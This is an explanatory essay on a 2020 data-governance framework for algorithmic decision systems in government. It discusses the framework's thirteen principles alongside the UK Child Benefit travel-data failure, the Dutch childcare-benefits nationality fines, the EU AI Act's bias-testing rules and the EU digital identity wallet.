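# Data governance for trustworthy AI in government: the 2020 framework of Janssen, Brous, Estevez, Barbosa and Janowski

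## What the 2020 paper is and the problem it addresses

Data governance is the rules and authority that determine who may make which decisions about an organisation's data, and who is accountable when something goes wrong. It matters particularly to governments because they increasingly use software to make or prepare decisions about individuals, such as who gets a school place or whose benefit claim needs checking. That software relies on records that may be old, incomplete or collected by somebody else for another purpose.

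Janssen, Brous and colleagues (2020), in *Data governance*, argued that a public body can trust an algorithmic system only if it governs the data the system uses. They called such a system a Big Data Algorithmic System (BDAS), which consists of the data, algorithm, people and procedures that together produce decisions. They proposed thirteen principles for governing these systems, first within one organisation and then between several.

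### The authors and the kind of work

Marijn Janssen is professor of ICT and governance at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, and Paul Brous was a researcher in his group. Elsa Estevez held a UNESCO chair in digital governance at the Universidad Nacional del Sur in Argentina. Luís Barbosa, professor of informatics at the University of Minho in Portugal, was also deputy head of the United Nations University's unit on electronic governance. Tomasz Janowski, the fifth author, had been the founding head of that unit and was by then at Gdańsk University of Technology in Poland.

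The article went online on 21 June 2020 and appears in volume 37, issue 3 of *Government Information Quarterly*, a journal that Janssen and Janowski edited. Janowski and Janssen (2015) announced their new role in *Tribute to John Bertot and message from the incoming Editors-in-Chief*. A conference biography, ICEGOV's *Tomasz Janowski*, also lists Janowski as co-editor and gives the same university posts as the 2020 paper. Their editorial role is relevant to anyone who takes publication in a journal as a sign of outside scrutiny.

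The eight-page paper is conceptual. Its authors review earlier writing on data governance, develop a model from it and list their principles. They collected no data, studied no agency and ran no test. They also do not explain how they chose the literature. The paper can give reasons for a measure but cannot show that it works.

### Imperfect data and nobody to answer for it

Janssen and colleagues start from how a government agency combines its own records with records from partner organisations and data from sources whose controllers it may not know. They argue that without some control over this combined data, an algorithmic system is too risky to use for important decisions. By trust they mean an organisation's trust in its own system, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They bring in the citizen who receives the decision when they discuss law, ethics and public values.

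Data quality is the fitness of data for a given use. Janssen et al. list seven dimensions: accuracy, timeliness, completeness, consistency, objectivity, believability and relevance. The list comes from older research into what users want from data. In *Beyond accuracy*, Wang and Strong (1996) observed that many earlier studies had treated accuracy as the only dimension or as one of a few. Distinguishing the dimensions helps because each fault needs a different repair. Two departments that spell a name differently need a common standard, while a department whose records are out of date needs a way to hear about changes.

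Janssen and colleagues give the example of someone who moves house but whose old address stays on record. The address was entered correctly but is now wrong. Links between databases make the problem worse because they spread the old address to every system that draws on the first one. A program that checks whether entries in two databases belong to the same person may then also make mistakes.

The central problem for Janssen and colleagues is that data is never perfect, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a wrong decision. The organisation that supplied the data can reply that data quality never reaches 100 per cent, and may even have said so in the data usage agreement. The organisation that operates the system can reply that the data was poor. Both may be right, which leaves nobody answerable to the person affected by the decision. The supplier of the algorithm, a third party,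 makes responsibility harder still to assign. Janssen and colleagues point out that if a system goes wrong because of odd readings from several sensors, it may be hard even to establish the cause.

They offer no real case, but a similar one has since occurred in Britain. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Some claimants moved abroad without telling HMRC, which created a version of the old-address problem. To find them, HMRC used travel records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The National Audit Office, parliament's spending watchdog, describes what followed in its report *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

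HMRC knew that the travel records show only an intention to travel, so a passenger who cancels a trip can look like one who left. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore searched the payroll tax system for signs that a claimant was still working in Britain, which removed 12 per cent of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. When HMRC scaled the scheme up in August 2025, it dropped this check from the start of the process because it could not use experienced staff as planned and judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.

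HMRC then opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments as it opened them. People who had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home over the land border with Ireland looked as if they had never returned. According to the National Audit Office's analysis, HMRC confirmed that 38 per cent of the cases it investigated were ineligible, compared with 54 per cent in the pilot. Another 59 per cent proved eligible or were dropped once HMRC had brought back a simpler payroll check. The two stages are hard to compare, and HMRC attributes the difference to a later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without further documents.

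No single senior official owned the scheme. Operational staff decided to drop the check without a formal risk assessment, and HMRC's agreement with the Home Office did not require it to tell the Home Office about such changes. HMRC has accepted that its oversight was weak. The scheme went wrong without any sophisticated machine learning. The data had known flaws that the check made up for, and nobody was responsible for asking what would happen if it were removed.

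Scholars of computing call this the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell who is to blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) traces the problem through every stage of a machine-learning project, from framing the problem through rounds of training to monitoring the finished model. Outside suppliers add more contributors. Data vendors, model developers, platform providers and employers share responsibility for hiring software, which makes even measuring bias difficult, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026). The organisation that uses the finished system is expected to manage risks it may know nothing about. Two of the three reasons given in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) are that suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably to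 protect commercial secrets, and that a supplier may not have noticed that it created a risk.

Janssen and colleagues want providers and operators to define and share their responsibilities, but don't say how to divide them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests holding each party responsible according to what it contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, with primary responsibility staying with the regulated user of the system. By that standard, HMRC would bear most of the responsibility for the Child Benefit failure, because it knew the limits of the data and controlled the check.

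### What the authors mean by data governance

Janssen and colleagues begin their remedy by defining data governance broadly, as organisations and their staff setting, applying and monitoring rules and authority so that data and algorithms function properly and someone is accountable for them. This governance covers the entire life cycle of data and algorithms, within and across organisations.

The older definitions that they quote cover only data or information. The 2009 handbook of DAMA, an association of data managers, defines governance as authority and control over the management of data. Plotkin's 2013 book on data stewardship defines it as a system of decision rights and accountabilities for information-related processes. The 2020 definition adds algorithms, which can fail even when each record is correct, for instance because an agency trained them on biased past decisions. It also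 covers changes to data and algorithms over time, from the collection of a record to its destruction, so approval at launch is not enough. Finally, it covers relations between organisations, such as the provider and the operator in the earlier example, neither of which has authority over the other. This last addition is the hardest to put into practice, because a rule that binds two agencies needs an agreement between them.

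Newer writers use the term more broadly. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) count seven states of information, including collected, inferred, generated and acted upon, and say that classical governance covers only the first. The 2020 paper falls between classical governance and this broader view. Janssen et al. want agencies to monitor a system's outcomes as part of the data's life cycle, but they were thinking of systems that deliver a decision, and hardly of software that then acts by itself.

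Governance also differs from management. *Designing Data Governance* (Khatri and Brown, 2010), which the 2020 paper draws on, defines governance as determining which decisions an organisation has to make and who makes them, and management as making those decisions and carrying them out. For example, establishing who may set data quality standards is governance, while choosing the actual measures is management. In the Child Benefit scheme, running the payroll check was a management task, but who had the authority to drop it was a governance question that HMRC had left open. Janssen and colleagues use a third term, "governing", for creating and running the whole arrangement. They count data management as part of governing, so the distinction is less sharp in their paper than in Khatri and Brown's.

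### Three approaches, and the cost of too much governance

An organisation can go about this in three ways, which the authors treat as complementary.

Planning and control follows the yearly budget. Managers set objectives, projects compete for money, and someone evaluates the results at the end of the cycle. Its advantage is that the procedures are repeatable and an auditor can verify them. Critics say it adapts slowly, but the authors reply that continuous monitoring can correct plans along the way. That requires monitoring the right thing. A cross-government board approved the wider use of travel data based on HMRC's pilot, with an estimated return of 14 to 1. The pilot included the payroll check, but the approval terms did not require HMRC to return to the board when it changed the process.

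The organisational approach creates reporting lines and posts, such as a chief data officer, a chief privacy officer, and data stewards who are formally accountable for looking after particular data. It gives people someone to turn to, which the Child Benefit scheme lacked. Its weakness is that data does not flow along the lines of an organisation chart, a point Janssen and colleagues make about data governance in general. An algorithmic system typically draws on data from several departments, and someone with authority in only one of them cannot govern it. Even with these posts in place, the result can be duplicate records and unclear responsibility.

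In the risk-based approach, an agency identifies what could go wrong with a given system and chooses safeguards to match. The data may be missing, stolen, outdated, inaccurate or biased, and each AI project could undergo a risk audit before it starts. Janssen and his colleagues call this approach particularly relevant because it directs effort to where harm is likely and does not aim at complete control, which they consider unreachable. They do not mention its obvious weakness, which is that it depends on how well somebody judges the risk and whether they judge it again later. HMRC carried out an equality impact assessment at the outset, in which it foresaw that the scheme would catch eligible families and expected them to suffer a small administrative burden. Many of them then lost their payments without warning, and some received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

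Janssen and colleagues warn that too much governance brings excessive overhead and lower performance, while too little leaves responsibilities unclear and risks uncontrolled. They do not say how an agency can recognise the right amount. The second rollout of the Child Benefit scheme gives some idea of how much caution can slow a system down. HMRC restarted in March 2026 with an upfront payroll check, a month's grace before any suspension and a cap of 50 new cases a week, later raised to 100. At 100 a week, opening the enquiries of the first rollout would have taken about four and a half years. HMRC plans to go faster as it gains confidence, but an agency that made such precautions permanent would lose a good part of the savings it built the system to achieve.

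### The thirteen principles

The paper ends with a table of principles, whose names are these:

| No. | Principle | No. | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluate data quality and bias | 8 | Collecting data at the source |
| 2 | Detect changing patterns | 9 | Minimise authorisation to access data |
| 3 | Need to know | 10 | Distributed storage of data |
| 4 | Bug bounty | 11 | Data stewards |
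| 5 | Inform when sharing | 12 | Separation of concerns |
| 6 | Data separation | 13 | Usefulness |
| 7 | Citizens' control of data | | |

They differ in kind. "Data stewards" names a role that an agency either has or has not filled, "detect changing patterns" is an ongoing task, and "usefulness" is closer to an attitude, which an auditor would struggle to verify.

The paper is also inconsistent about the number of design principles. The abstract and the table both give 13, but the closing text describes the same table as an overview of 12, with no explanation. One principle may have been added late without the text being updated, though this is a guess. The
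number to use is 13, since that is how many principles have a name and a description.

Brous and Janssen had worked on data governance principles before. In *Coordinating Decision-Making in Data Management Activities*, Brous, Janssen and Vilminko-Heikkinen (2016) reviewed 35 sources and arrived at four principles: organisation, alignment with business needs, compliance and common understanding. That review's unit of analysis was the single organisation. The 2020 paper neither cites the review nor explains how its own thirteen principles relate to those four.

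## Keeping data correct and checking the decisions made from it

Five of the thirteen principles concern whether records and the decisions based on them are correct. The table lists these principles separately, but in practice an agency would follow them roughly in order, starting with the one about the person who looks after the data.

### Stewards, collection at the source and base registries

Janssen and colleagues prefer stewardship to ownership because it is hard to say who owns data. They compare data to household electricity, which the homeowner, the tenant, the utility company and the government that taxes it could all claim. A steward does not own the data but is responsible for its quality and security and for how others use it.

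One objection is that the term has several meanings. Verhulst (2025), in *Data Stewardship Decoded*, distinguishes four: a set of skills, a role within an organisation, an intermediary organisation that helps others share data, and a set of principles. For the role, Verhulst, who co-founded two organisations that train data stewards, describes someone who builds partnerships so that outside bodies can reuse data for the public good. Security and compliance mostly stay with others, such as the chief data officer. In contrast, the steward in the 2020 paper investigates and corrects errors such as a wrong address. An agency could therefore appoint a data steward and still have nobody with the authority to change a record. To avoid this, it can specify in the appointment which records the steward is responsible for, whether the steward may correct them and how quickly the steward must respond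 to a reported error.

Stewards should collect data at the source, a principle that Janssen and colleagues take from Michael Hammer's 1990 article on redesigning business processes. For example, an agency that needs an address should get it from the resident or the municipality where the resident registers, not from another agency's file. The agency then knows how the data was created and avoids the errors that copying adds. The principle doesn't help if the source fails to report a change, such as a move to a new address.

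The data then goes into a base registry, an authoritative source for one kind of data that other public bodies reuse. The authors adopt the European Commission's definition, which makes one organisation responsible for collecting, using, updating and preserving the information. Having one responsible organisation matters because they also describe several stewards caring for similar data, and someone who finds an error needs to know whom to tell.

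When another organisation finds an error in a record, it tells the registry's steward and waits for an answer before using the record. The steward investigates, updates the record if necessary and informs the organisation. This stops the organisation from acting on data it doubts or fixing the mistake only in its own copy.

However, the procedure sets no deadline for the steward and doesn't specify what happens to the claimant in the meantime. HMRC suspended Child Benefit while it made its enquiries, so families went without the money. An agency could instead keep paying until the steward answers and recover any overpayment later. The steward also informs only the organisation that reported the error, although other users of the registry may hold the same wrong address. Janssen and colleagues acknowledged that there were hardly any good practices for governing data in algorithmic systems.

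### Checks on the whole system

A system can make bad decisions even from correct records, so Janssen and colleagues set out a model that covers the whole system. Regulations, such as data protection and freedom of information laws, are at the top. Within these, the agency writes policies on how people may treat data and algorithms, adopts principles, and establishes procedures such as audits and sampling. The input data, the algorithm that processes it and the resulting decisions are below. The model also includes the algorithm's training. Audits and other controls apply to inputs, processing and outputs.

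Janssen and colleagues want accountability at this level because automation obscures who decides. Officials just pass on a result, and the person affected can't see who or what produced it. Publishing the algorithm would not solve this, because data and algorithms are mainly for machines to process, and few people could understand them, let alone scrutinise them. Janssen and colleagues therefore consider transparency necessary but insufficient, and add risk assessments, audits, sampling, quality checks and clear responsibilities.

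Research on algorithm registers supports them. These registers are public lists in which governments describe the algorithms they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied the register of an unnamed Dutch city, focusing on Avola, a program that applies the legal rules on welfare and advises caseworkers on whether an applicant is eligible. Eight people took part: four from the city, two from the municipal ombudsman and two from civil society organisations. Six of them annotated a map of the system and its oversight, and marked what the register left unexplained.

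The city stated in the register that it had assessed Avola's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but it did not state who took part or what they found. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment, in which the city had written that errors were too marginal to quantify. The city did not track the error rate, so it could not have published it even in a fuller register entry. This is one system in one city, and the researchers did not interview Avola's developer, which may have tested the system more thoroughly than the assessment indicates. Still, the case shows that an agency can disclose a good deal about a system without having measured how well it works.

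### An invented example

The following example is invented. An agency tests its system on 10,000 benefit claims, after staff have established by hand which of them are wrong. The system flags claims for investigation, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong claims | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 320 | 80 | 400 |
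| Correct claims flagged | 380 | 285 | 665 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 15% | 7% |

The system flags 400 wrong claims and correctly leaves 8,835 others unflagged, so it is right in 92.35 per cent of cases. We can learn little from that figure, because a system that flagged no claims would be right in 95 per cent.

The false positive rate, the share of correct claims that the system flags, is more informative. It is 5 per cent in group A (380 of 7,600) and 15 per cent in group B (285 of 1,900). The system finds 80 per cent of the wrong claims in each group, and both groups make mistakes equally often, but someone in group B with a correct claim is three times as likely to face an investigation as someone in group A with one.

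To find out why, the agency examines the 285 correct claims that the system flagged in group B. In 190 of them, the address on the claim differs from the one in the base registry. People in group B move more often, and the registry still has their old addresses. The agency reports this to the registry's steward, who confirms the moves, updates the addresses and informs the agency. The agency then runs the claims again. If nothing else changes, 95 false flags remain in group B and its false positive rate falls to 5 per cent, the same as in group A. The share of flags that are right rises from 37.6 per cent (400 of 1,065) to 45.7 per cent (400 of 875).

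The agency could instead have made the algorithm more lenient towards group B, but the wrong addresses would then have stayed in the registry and continued to mislead every other user. The corrected registry will become outdated again unless people who move get an easier way to report their new address.

In practice, groups rarely match on every rate. If 10 per cent of group B's claims were wrong instead of 5, and the system still had the same detection and false positive rates in both groups, 64 per cent of its flags in group B would be right, against 45.7 per cent in group A. An agency that has to "evaluate bias" must therefore decide which rates ought to be equal, and the 2020 paper offers no guidance on that. The agency must also check claims that the system did not flag, because otherwise it cannot learn how many wrong ones the system missed.

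Some months later, the share of claims the system flags goes up. Under the second principle, the agency must investigate why and check whether the results are still valid. Janssen and colleagues suggest taking samples or comparing the results with earlier ones or with manual decisions. Staff check a random sample of 200 flagged claims and confirm that 40, or 20 per cent, are wrong. The margin of error at the 95 per cent confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200), or about 5.5 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 14.5 and 25.5 per cent.

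Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall from 37.6 per cent in the first test, let alone from the 45.7 per cent reached after the correction. If the system were flagging more claims because more claims were wrong, the share of correct flags should have risen. The fall suggests that many of the additional flags are false alarms, perhaps because a data supplier changed its address format. The agency has to revalidate the system before relying on the flags again.

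That requires a larger sample. If the flags are still divided between the groups as they were after the correction, only about 40 of the 200 claims come from group B, and the margin of error for that group is around 12 points. Watching for change also misses problems that were there from the start, such as the 15 per cent false positive rate in group B.

### Appeals, rewards and outside experts

People who receive a decision should be able to appeal, and Janssen and colleagues want agencies to use appeals to improve the system. To do that, somebody has to look at the appeals together. In the Dutch city, complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case, and De Troya and colleagues suspect that nobody analyses them as a group. If so, a systematic error could go unnoticed. In the invented example, 190 appeals about addresses would look like 190 separate mistakes until someone counted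 them. Appeals also reveal only errors that work against the person affected, since nobody appeals a mistake in their favour.

The fourth principle, bug bounty, is based on software companies' practice of paying people to report faults. Janssen and colleagues would extend the rewards to errors, discrimination and bias in data, algorithms and the procedures around them, though they say rewards can't replace auditors. They also want agencies to sanction mistakes, which could discourage the staff who know a system best from reporting their own mistakes. A programmer outside the agency can find a security hole by trying out its website, but nobody could have found the gap between groups A and B without seeing the outcomes of thousands of claims.

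Someone outside the agency therefore needs deeper access. Janssen and colleagues propose opening data, algorithms and processes to controlled groups, which could include auditors, scientists and members of the public with the right tools. They advise against opening them to everyone, because hackers could exploit any faults this revealed. According to De Troya and colleagues, government auditors and academics who criticise algorithm registers have similarly suggested aiming them at oversight bodies and watchdogs, who can understand technical information and act for the people affected. But the Dutch case suggests that access is of limited use unless the agency has also recorded its errors.

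### Testing for bias when sensitive data is scarce

The agency in the example could compare its groups only because it knew which group each person belonged to. If the groups differ by ethnic origin or health, Janssen and colleagues want agencies to collect as little of this data as possible, since nobody can misuse data that doesn't exist. They do not discuss the conflict between this aim and testing for bias, though they allow exceptions for purposes such as better decisions, which could cover such a test. Leaving the sensitive data out of the system does not prevent bias either, since old addresses were enough to put group B at a disadvantage in the example.

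The European Union has addressed this conflict in its AI Act of 2024. Article 10 sets data governance rules for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The law firm Osborne Clarke gives the current wording in its marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The data used to train, validate and test a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for its purpose. Developers must consider where the data came from and why it was originally collected. They must also examine it for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and take measures against any they find.

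The Act specifically addresses systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. In the first test of the invented example, the system flagged 18.25 per cent of group B's claims and 8.75 per cent of group A's. If the agency trained a new version on these flags instead of confirmed results, the new version would learn to flag group B's claims about twice as often as group A's.

The fifth paragraph of Article 10 used to allow providers of high-risk systems to process "special categories" of sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, health or political opinions, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and models. The new article also covers deployers, meaning organisations that use a system under their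 own authority, so a benefits agency that bought its system from a supplier can rely on it too. However, for deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a creates no duty to test.

An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if it cannot do so with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict its reuse, control and document access, and keep it from other parties. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The European Commission had proposed to relax "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but lawmakers restored the stricter test, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU's data protection bodies had also asked for strict necessity and, according to a summary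 on the legal news site Mondaq, wanted to limit the permission to cases where the risk from bias is sufficiently serious.

The Omnibus also postponed Article 10, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Article 4a already applies, so developers can test for bias before Article 10 obliges them to.

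The law thus allows a public body to make the comparison, but an agency that never recorded ethnic origin has nothing to compare. The duty to delete the data is also hard to reconcile with the second principle, because an agency may need the same data again when the pattern of outcomes changes. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would exclude the outside experts whom Janssen and colleagues want to let in, so the agency would have to run the tests itself and give the experts only the totals. Comparisons by gender, age or address are easier because these are not special categories, although ordinary data protection law still applies to them.

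### Algorithms that people can inspect

Janssen and colleagues prefer "white-box" algorithms, where a person can follow how the inputs lead to a decision, over "black-box" ones, where nobody can. They want people to set the rules, and would use AI to improve them or derive new ones. Taken strictly, this allows rule engines, short decision trees and simple scorecards, but rules out deciding cases with most neural networks, including the large language models behind today's chatbots. That excludes a lot, given that they describe algorithmic systems as often based on machine learning and neural networks.

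The AI Act is less demanding. It requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The system must also be able to keep logs, and the people overseeing it must be able to override or stop it.

If an algorithm can be inspected, an official can tell a claimant which rule led to the decision, and an expert can spot a bad rule before it does harm. But Janssen and colleagues go too far when they suggest that explaining how inputs lead to decisions guarantees fairness. A rule that flags every claim whose address differs from the registry's is easy to inspect, yet it would have produced the 190 false flags in the invented example. Avola is also rule-based, and legal experts validated its rules, but outsiders could not find out how often it was wrong. De Troya and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an official register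 is out of date, Avola gives the wrong advice, and the caseworker follows it on the grounds that the program merely "implements the law".

Checks on opaque algorithms have to rely mainly on audits and sampling, which can measure a good deal without anyone looking inside the system. Every step in the invented example used only the records, the flags and the true outcomes, so it would have worked equally well with a neural network.

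Sampling is weaker at finding rare errors. After the correction in the example, the system left 9,125 claims unflagged, of which 100 were wrong. A random sample of 200 of these would have about a one in nine chance of including no wrong claims. Claimants also need to know why the system flagged them if they are to challenge the decision, and sampling does not provide that explanation.

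## Deciding who may see and share data

The remaining eight principles concern who may see data and what they may do with it. Even a correct record can harm someone if an official uses it for the wrong purpose.

### Inside one organisation

Janssen and colleagues propose four safeguards within an agency. The agency should separate personal from non-personal data, and sensitive data (such as gender, race, home address, health and political preference) from non-sensitive data. It should give access only to staff who need it. It should store data in several places so that nobody can easily combine it without permission, and divide responsibilities so that no single person can misuse the data.

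An agency that pays disability benefits could keep names and bank details in one database and medical reports in another, with different case numbers in each. Payment staff would use the first and medical assessors the second, while a separate unit held the list that matches the numbers. Anyone who wanted to combine the databases would need that unit's cooperation and the approval of the data protection officer, one of the conditions Janssen and colleagues suggest. This separation slows work down, and it doesn't make the medical reports anonymous, because a rare disease and a date of birth may be enough to identify someone.

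### Second nationalities in the Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority's benefits division kept data it did not need and used it against people. Parents can claim childcare benefit if they are Dutch or live in the Netherlands lawfully, so a Dutch citizen's second nationality is irrelevant to a claim. In its decision to fine the finance minister, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the data protection regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens described what the division did with this information.

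The regulator had advised the government in 2012 to stop processing second nationalities unnecessarily. In January 2014 the national population register stopped recording them for Dutch citizens, and in July 2015 the tax authority deleted them from its central system. But the benefits division had copied them into its own system, where some remained until 30 June 2020. In May 2018 that system listed 1.4 million people with dual nationality. The tax authority could not determine how many were Dutch citizens who had applied for childcare benefit. Its director-general had told the regulator in 2017 that the division held no such data on Dutch applicants. The division did not correct that statement until April 2019.

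Staff looking for organised fraud searched these records by nationality, including second nationality. In 2014 they requested details of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for benefits since the start of 2013, and the results included 6,074 applicants for childcare benefit. A similar search for Bulgarians found 363. An applicant who was both Dutch and Ghanaian could therefore face a fraud check because of their second nationality. The regulator found no evidence in the searches that nationality helped to detect organised fraud.

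From at least March 2016 to October 2018, the division's risk model, an algorithm that sent the 100 riskiest applications each month to staff for checking, used whether an applicant was Dutch. The model did not use second nationalities and counted people with dual nationality as Dutch. The division needed applicants' nationality to decide eligibility, but it reused this information to predict errors, and the information was too crude for that purpose. The regulator suggested a better indicator: whether the applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or a citizen of another country with a valid residence permit.

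The fines totalled €2.75 million: €750,000 for keeping data on second nationalities, and €1 million each for the fraud searches and the risk model, both of which the regulator judged discriminatory. It wrote that the unnecessary use of nationality had put applicants at greater risk of being wrongly labelled as fraudsters, and that some households had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The decision does not establish how many of those households came under suspicion because of their nationality.

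Separating the data and restricting access could have kept fraud staff from seeing people's second nationalities. Distributed storage would have helped only if each item was stored in a single place. The tax authority used several systems, but they held copies of the same data, so deleting it from one left it in another. Dividing responsibilities would probably have achieved little unless someone outside the team asked what the data was for, because searching by nationality was normal practice and a second official in the same team would presumably have approved it.

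### Sharing between organisations

When two organisations share data, neither can rely on its own rules alone. Janssen and colleagues therefore propose a trusted framework, a set of agreements, standards and controls that all participants accept.

Suppose an official at a benefits agency needs an address from a municipality. She first states who she is (identification), then proves it, perhaps with a smart card and a PIN (authentication). The municipality's system then checks what she is allowed to do (authorisation). For instance, she may read the address of someone with an open claim, but not change it or look up the neighbours. The municipality sends the address with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. The signature proves where the address came from, so the municipality cannot later deny having supplied it (non-repudiation).

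Permission to read a record does not prove who supplied it, though Janssen and colleagues write as if it did. A municipality can also sign a record that contains an old address, so a signature does not guarantee that the data are correct.

They list seven elements that a trusted framework may contain. The examples here are invented:

| Element | Example for sharing addresses |
|---|---|
| Requirements | The agency gets the current address and nothing else from the record |
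| Standards | Both organisations use the same address format and type of signature |
| Contracts and agreements | The municipality reports moves within two days, and the agency reports changes to its checks |
| Authorisation scheme | Only staff handling a claim may look up the claimant's address |
| Certification | An outside body confirms that both organisations follow the rules |
| Auditing | An auditor compares a sample of look-ups with open claims |
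| Enforcement | The municipality blocks officials who misuse their access |

The details matter as much as having all seven. HMRC's agreement with the Home Office, for example, did not require HMRC to report changes to its checks.

Enforcement is probably the hardest element for governments. Janssen and colleagues mention payment systems and mobile roaming as existing trusted frameworks. A payment network can expel a member that breaks its rules, but a municipality that cut off the benefits agency would hurt claimants who had done nothing wrong. An outside regulator can impose fines, but it may act late. The Dutch decision came almost 17 months after the benefits division had deleted the last of the second nationalities.

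### Answering a question without handing over the record

Under the "need to know" principle, organisations share as little data as possible and only for a specified purpose. Janssen and colleagues give the example of a service that needs to know whether a woman is old enough to vote. The registry compares her date of birth with today's date and tells the service only whether she is 18 or over. Because the service does not receive her age or date of birth, it cannot use them for, say, age-based advertising. The indicator that the Dutch regulator suggested could work the same way, giving a yes or no about eligibility instead of a nationality.

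However, a service that can ask several questions can work out the age anyway. If there are 100 possible ages, from 0 to 99, it asks each time about the middle of the remaining range. For a woman of 48, this goes as follows:

| Question | Answer | Ages still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or over? | No | 0–49 |
| 25 or over? | Yes | 25–49 |
| 37 or over? | Yes | 37–49 |
| 43 or over? | Yes | 43–49 |
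| 46 or over? | Yes | 46–49 |
| 48 or over? | Yes | 48–49 |
| 49 or over? | No | 48 |

Seven yes/no questions are always enough to find a person's age in years, because their answers can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, while six can distinguish only 64. Sixteen questions would reveal the exact date of birth, since a century has about 36,525 days and 2¹⁶ is 65,536. Repeating one harmless question can also reveal it. If a service asks every day whether a girl is 18, it will learn her date of birth on the day the answer changes.

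The registry therefore has to log who asks what about whom, and tie each question to a purpose. An electoral office, for example, could ask only whether someone has turned 18, and only when that person registers to vote. Several agencies could still pool their answers, and the registry could detect this only if it logged all their questions together. That log would show which services each person uses, so it would need protection too.

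### Informing people and giving them control

Janssen and colleagues say governments should also tell people when they share data about them, so that people can check the data and notice misuse. With such notice, a parent in the Child Benefit scheme who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin could have explained the missing return journey before HMRC suspended the payments.

Estonia's Data Tracker, a service on the state portal, already shows people which institutions have looked up their data and when. It covers only the databases that have joined it, and people have to log in to check it. An agency could instead message people about every look-up, but those who receive many routine messages may stop reading them. Janssen and colleagues overstate the benefit when they write that informing people would immediately reveal hacking or illegitimate sharing. The log is unlikely to record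 a hacker copying a database or an official reading out a record over the telephone.

Janssen and colleagues favour self-sovereign identity as a way to give people control of their data. People hold their own identity data and decide what to disclose to whom. A public body signs a digital document, such as a driving licence, and the holder keeps it on a phone. The holder shows it to a service, which checks the signature. The public body need not learn of the check, so it has no list of the services someone uses.

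The paper says this gives citizens "ownership" of their data, although elsewhere it favors stewardship over ownership. "Control over disclosure" is a better description, because people can decide whether to show their date of birth but cannot change it, and a base registry still has to confirm it.

### The European Digital Identity Wallet

The European Union has since adopted much of this idea. Its digital identity wallet is a mobile app for documents such as identity cards, driving licences, disability certificates and education records, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). State registers confirm that the information is correct, so the wallet combines base registries with user control, which Janssen and colleagues had presented as alternatives.

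The European Commission promises users control over what data they share and who can use it. Under the EU's 2024 regulation on digital identity, users can disclose one detail from a document and withhold the rest. Services must register which data they intend to request and may not ask for more, so a shop registered for an over-18 check could not ask further questions to work out a customer's exact age. Users can also see a log of what they have disclosed and to whom. However, to prove they are over 18 without showing a date of birth, they need either a separate confirmation of that fact signed by an issuer or a more advanced cryptographic proof.

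Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, as Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports. For example, if a wallet shows the same signature every time, two services can compare their records and recognise the same person, even if neither knows the name. Issuers can prevent this by supplying many copies with different signatures, each for a single use.

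Member states have until 24 December 2026 to offer a wallet, and most will miss the deadline. Only three had delivered one by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). The online tracker *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* also counted three in production on 26 October 2026. It listed Italy's and Denmark's wallets as "Live / Pending" and noted that the Danish app, AltID, could verify age and identity but lacked the full functions of an EU wallet. Germany will launch its wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027 with around 40 partners, according to Liang's *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet 'd-you'* (2026).

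On 2 December a senior Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, said that practically no country would meet the deadline, Daily Baltic reported. He may have meant certified wallets, since he added that the Commission was still developing the certification requirements. If so, some countries offer an app that people can install, but its security has no official approval yet. Making the wallets work together has also been difficult. At a test event in late 2025, 74 per cent of 570 tests between participants' systems succeeded, but only 44 per cent of 101 tests against the EU's own model software did, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. It is therefore too early to say whether the wallet reduces how much data services collect.

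### Do citizens and governments need consent or a blockchain?

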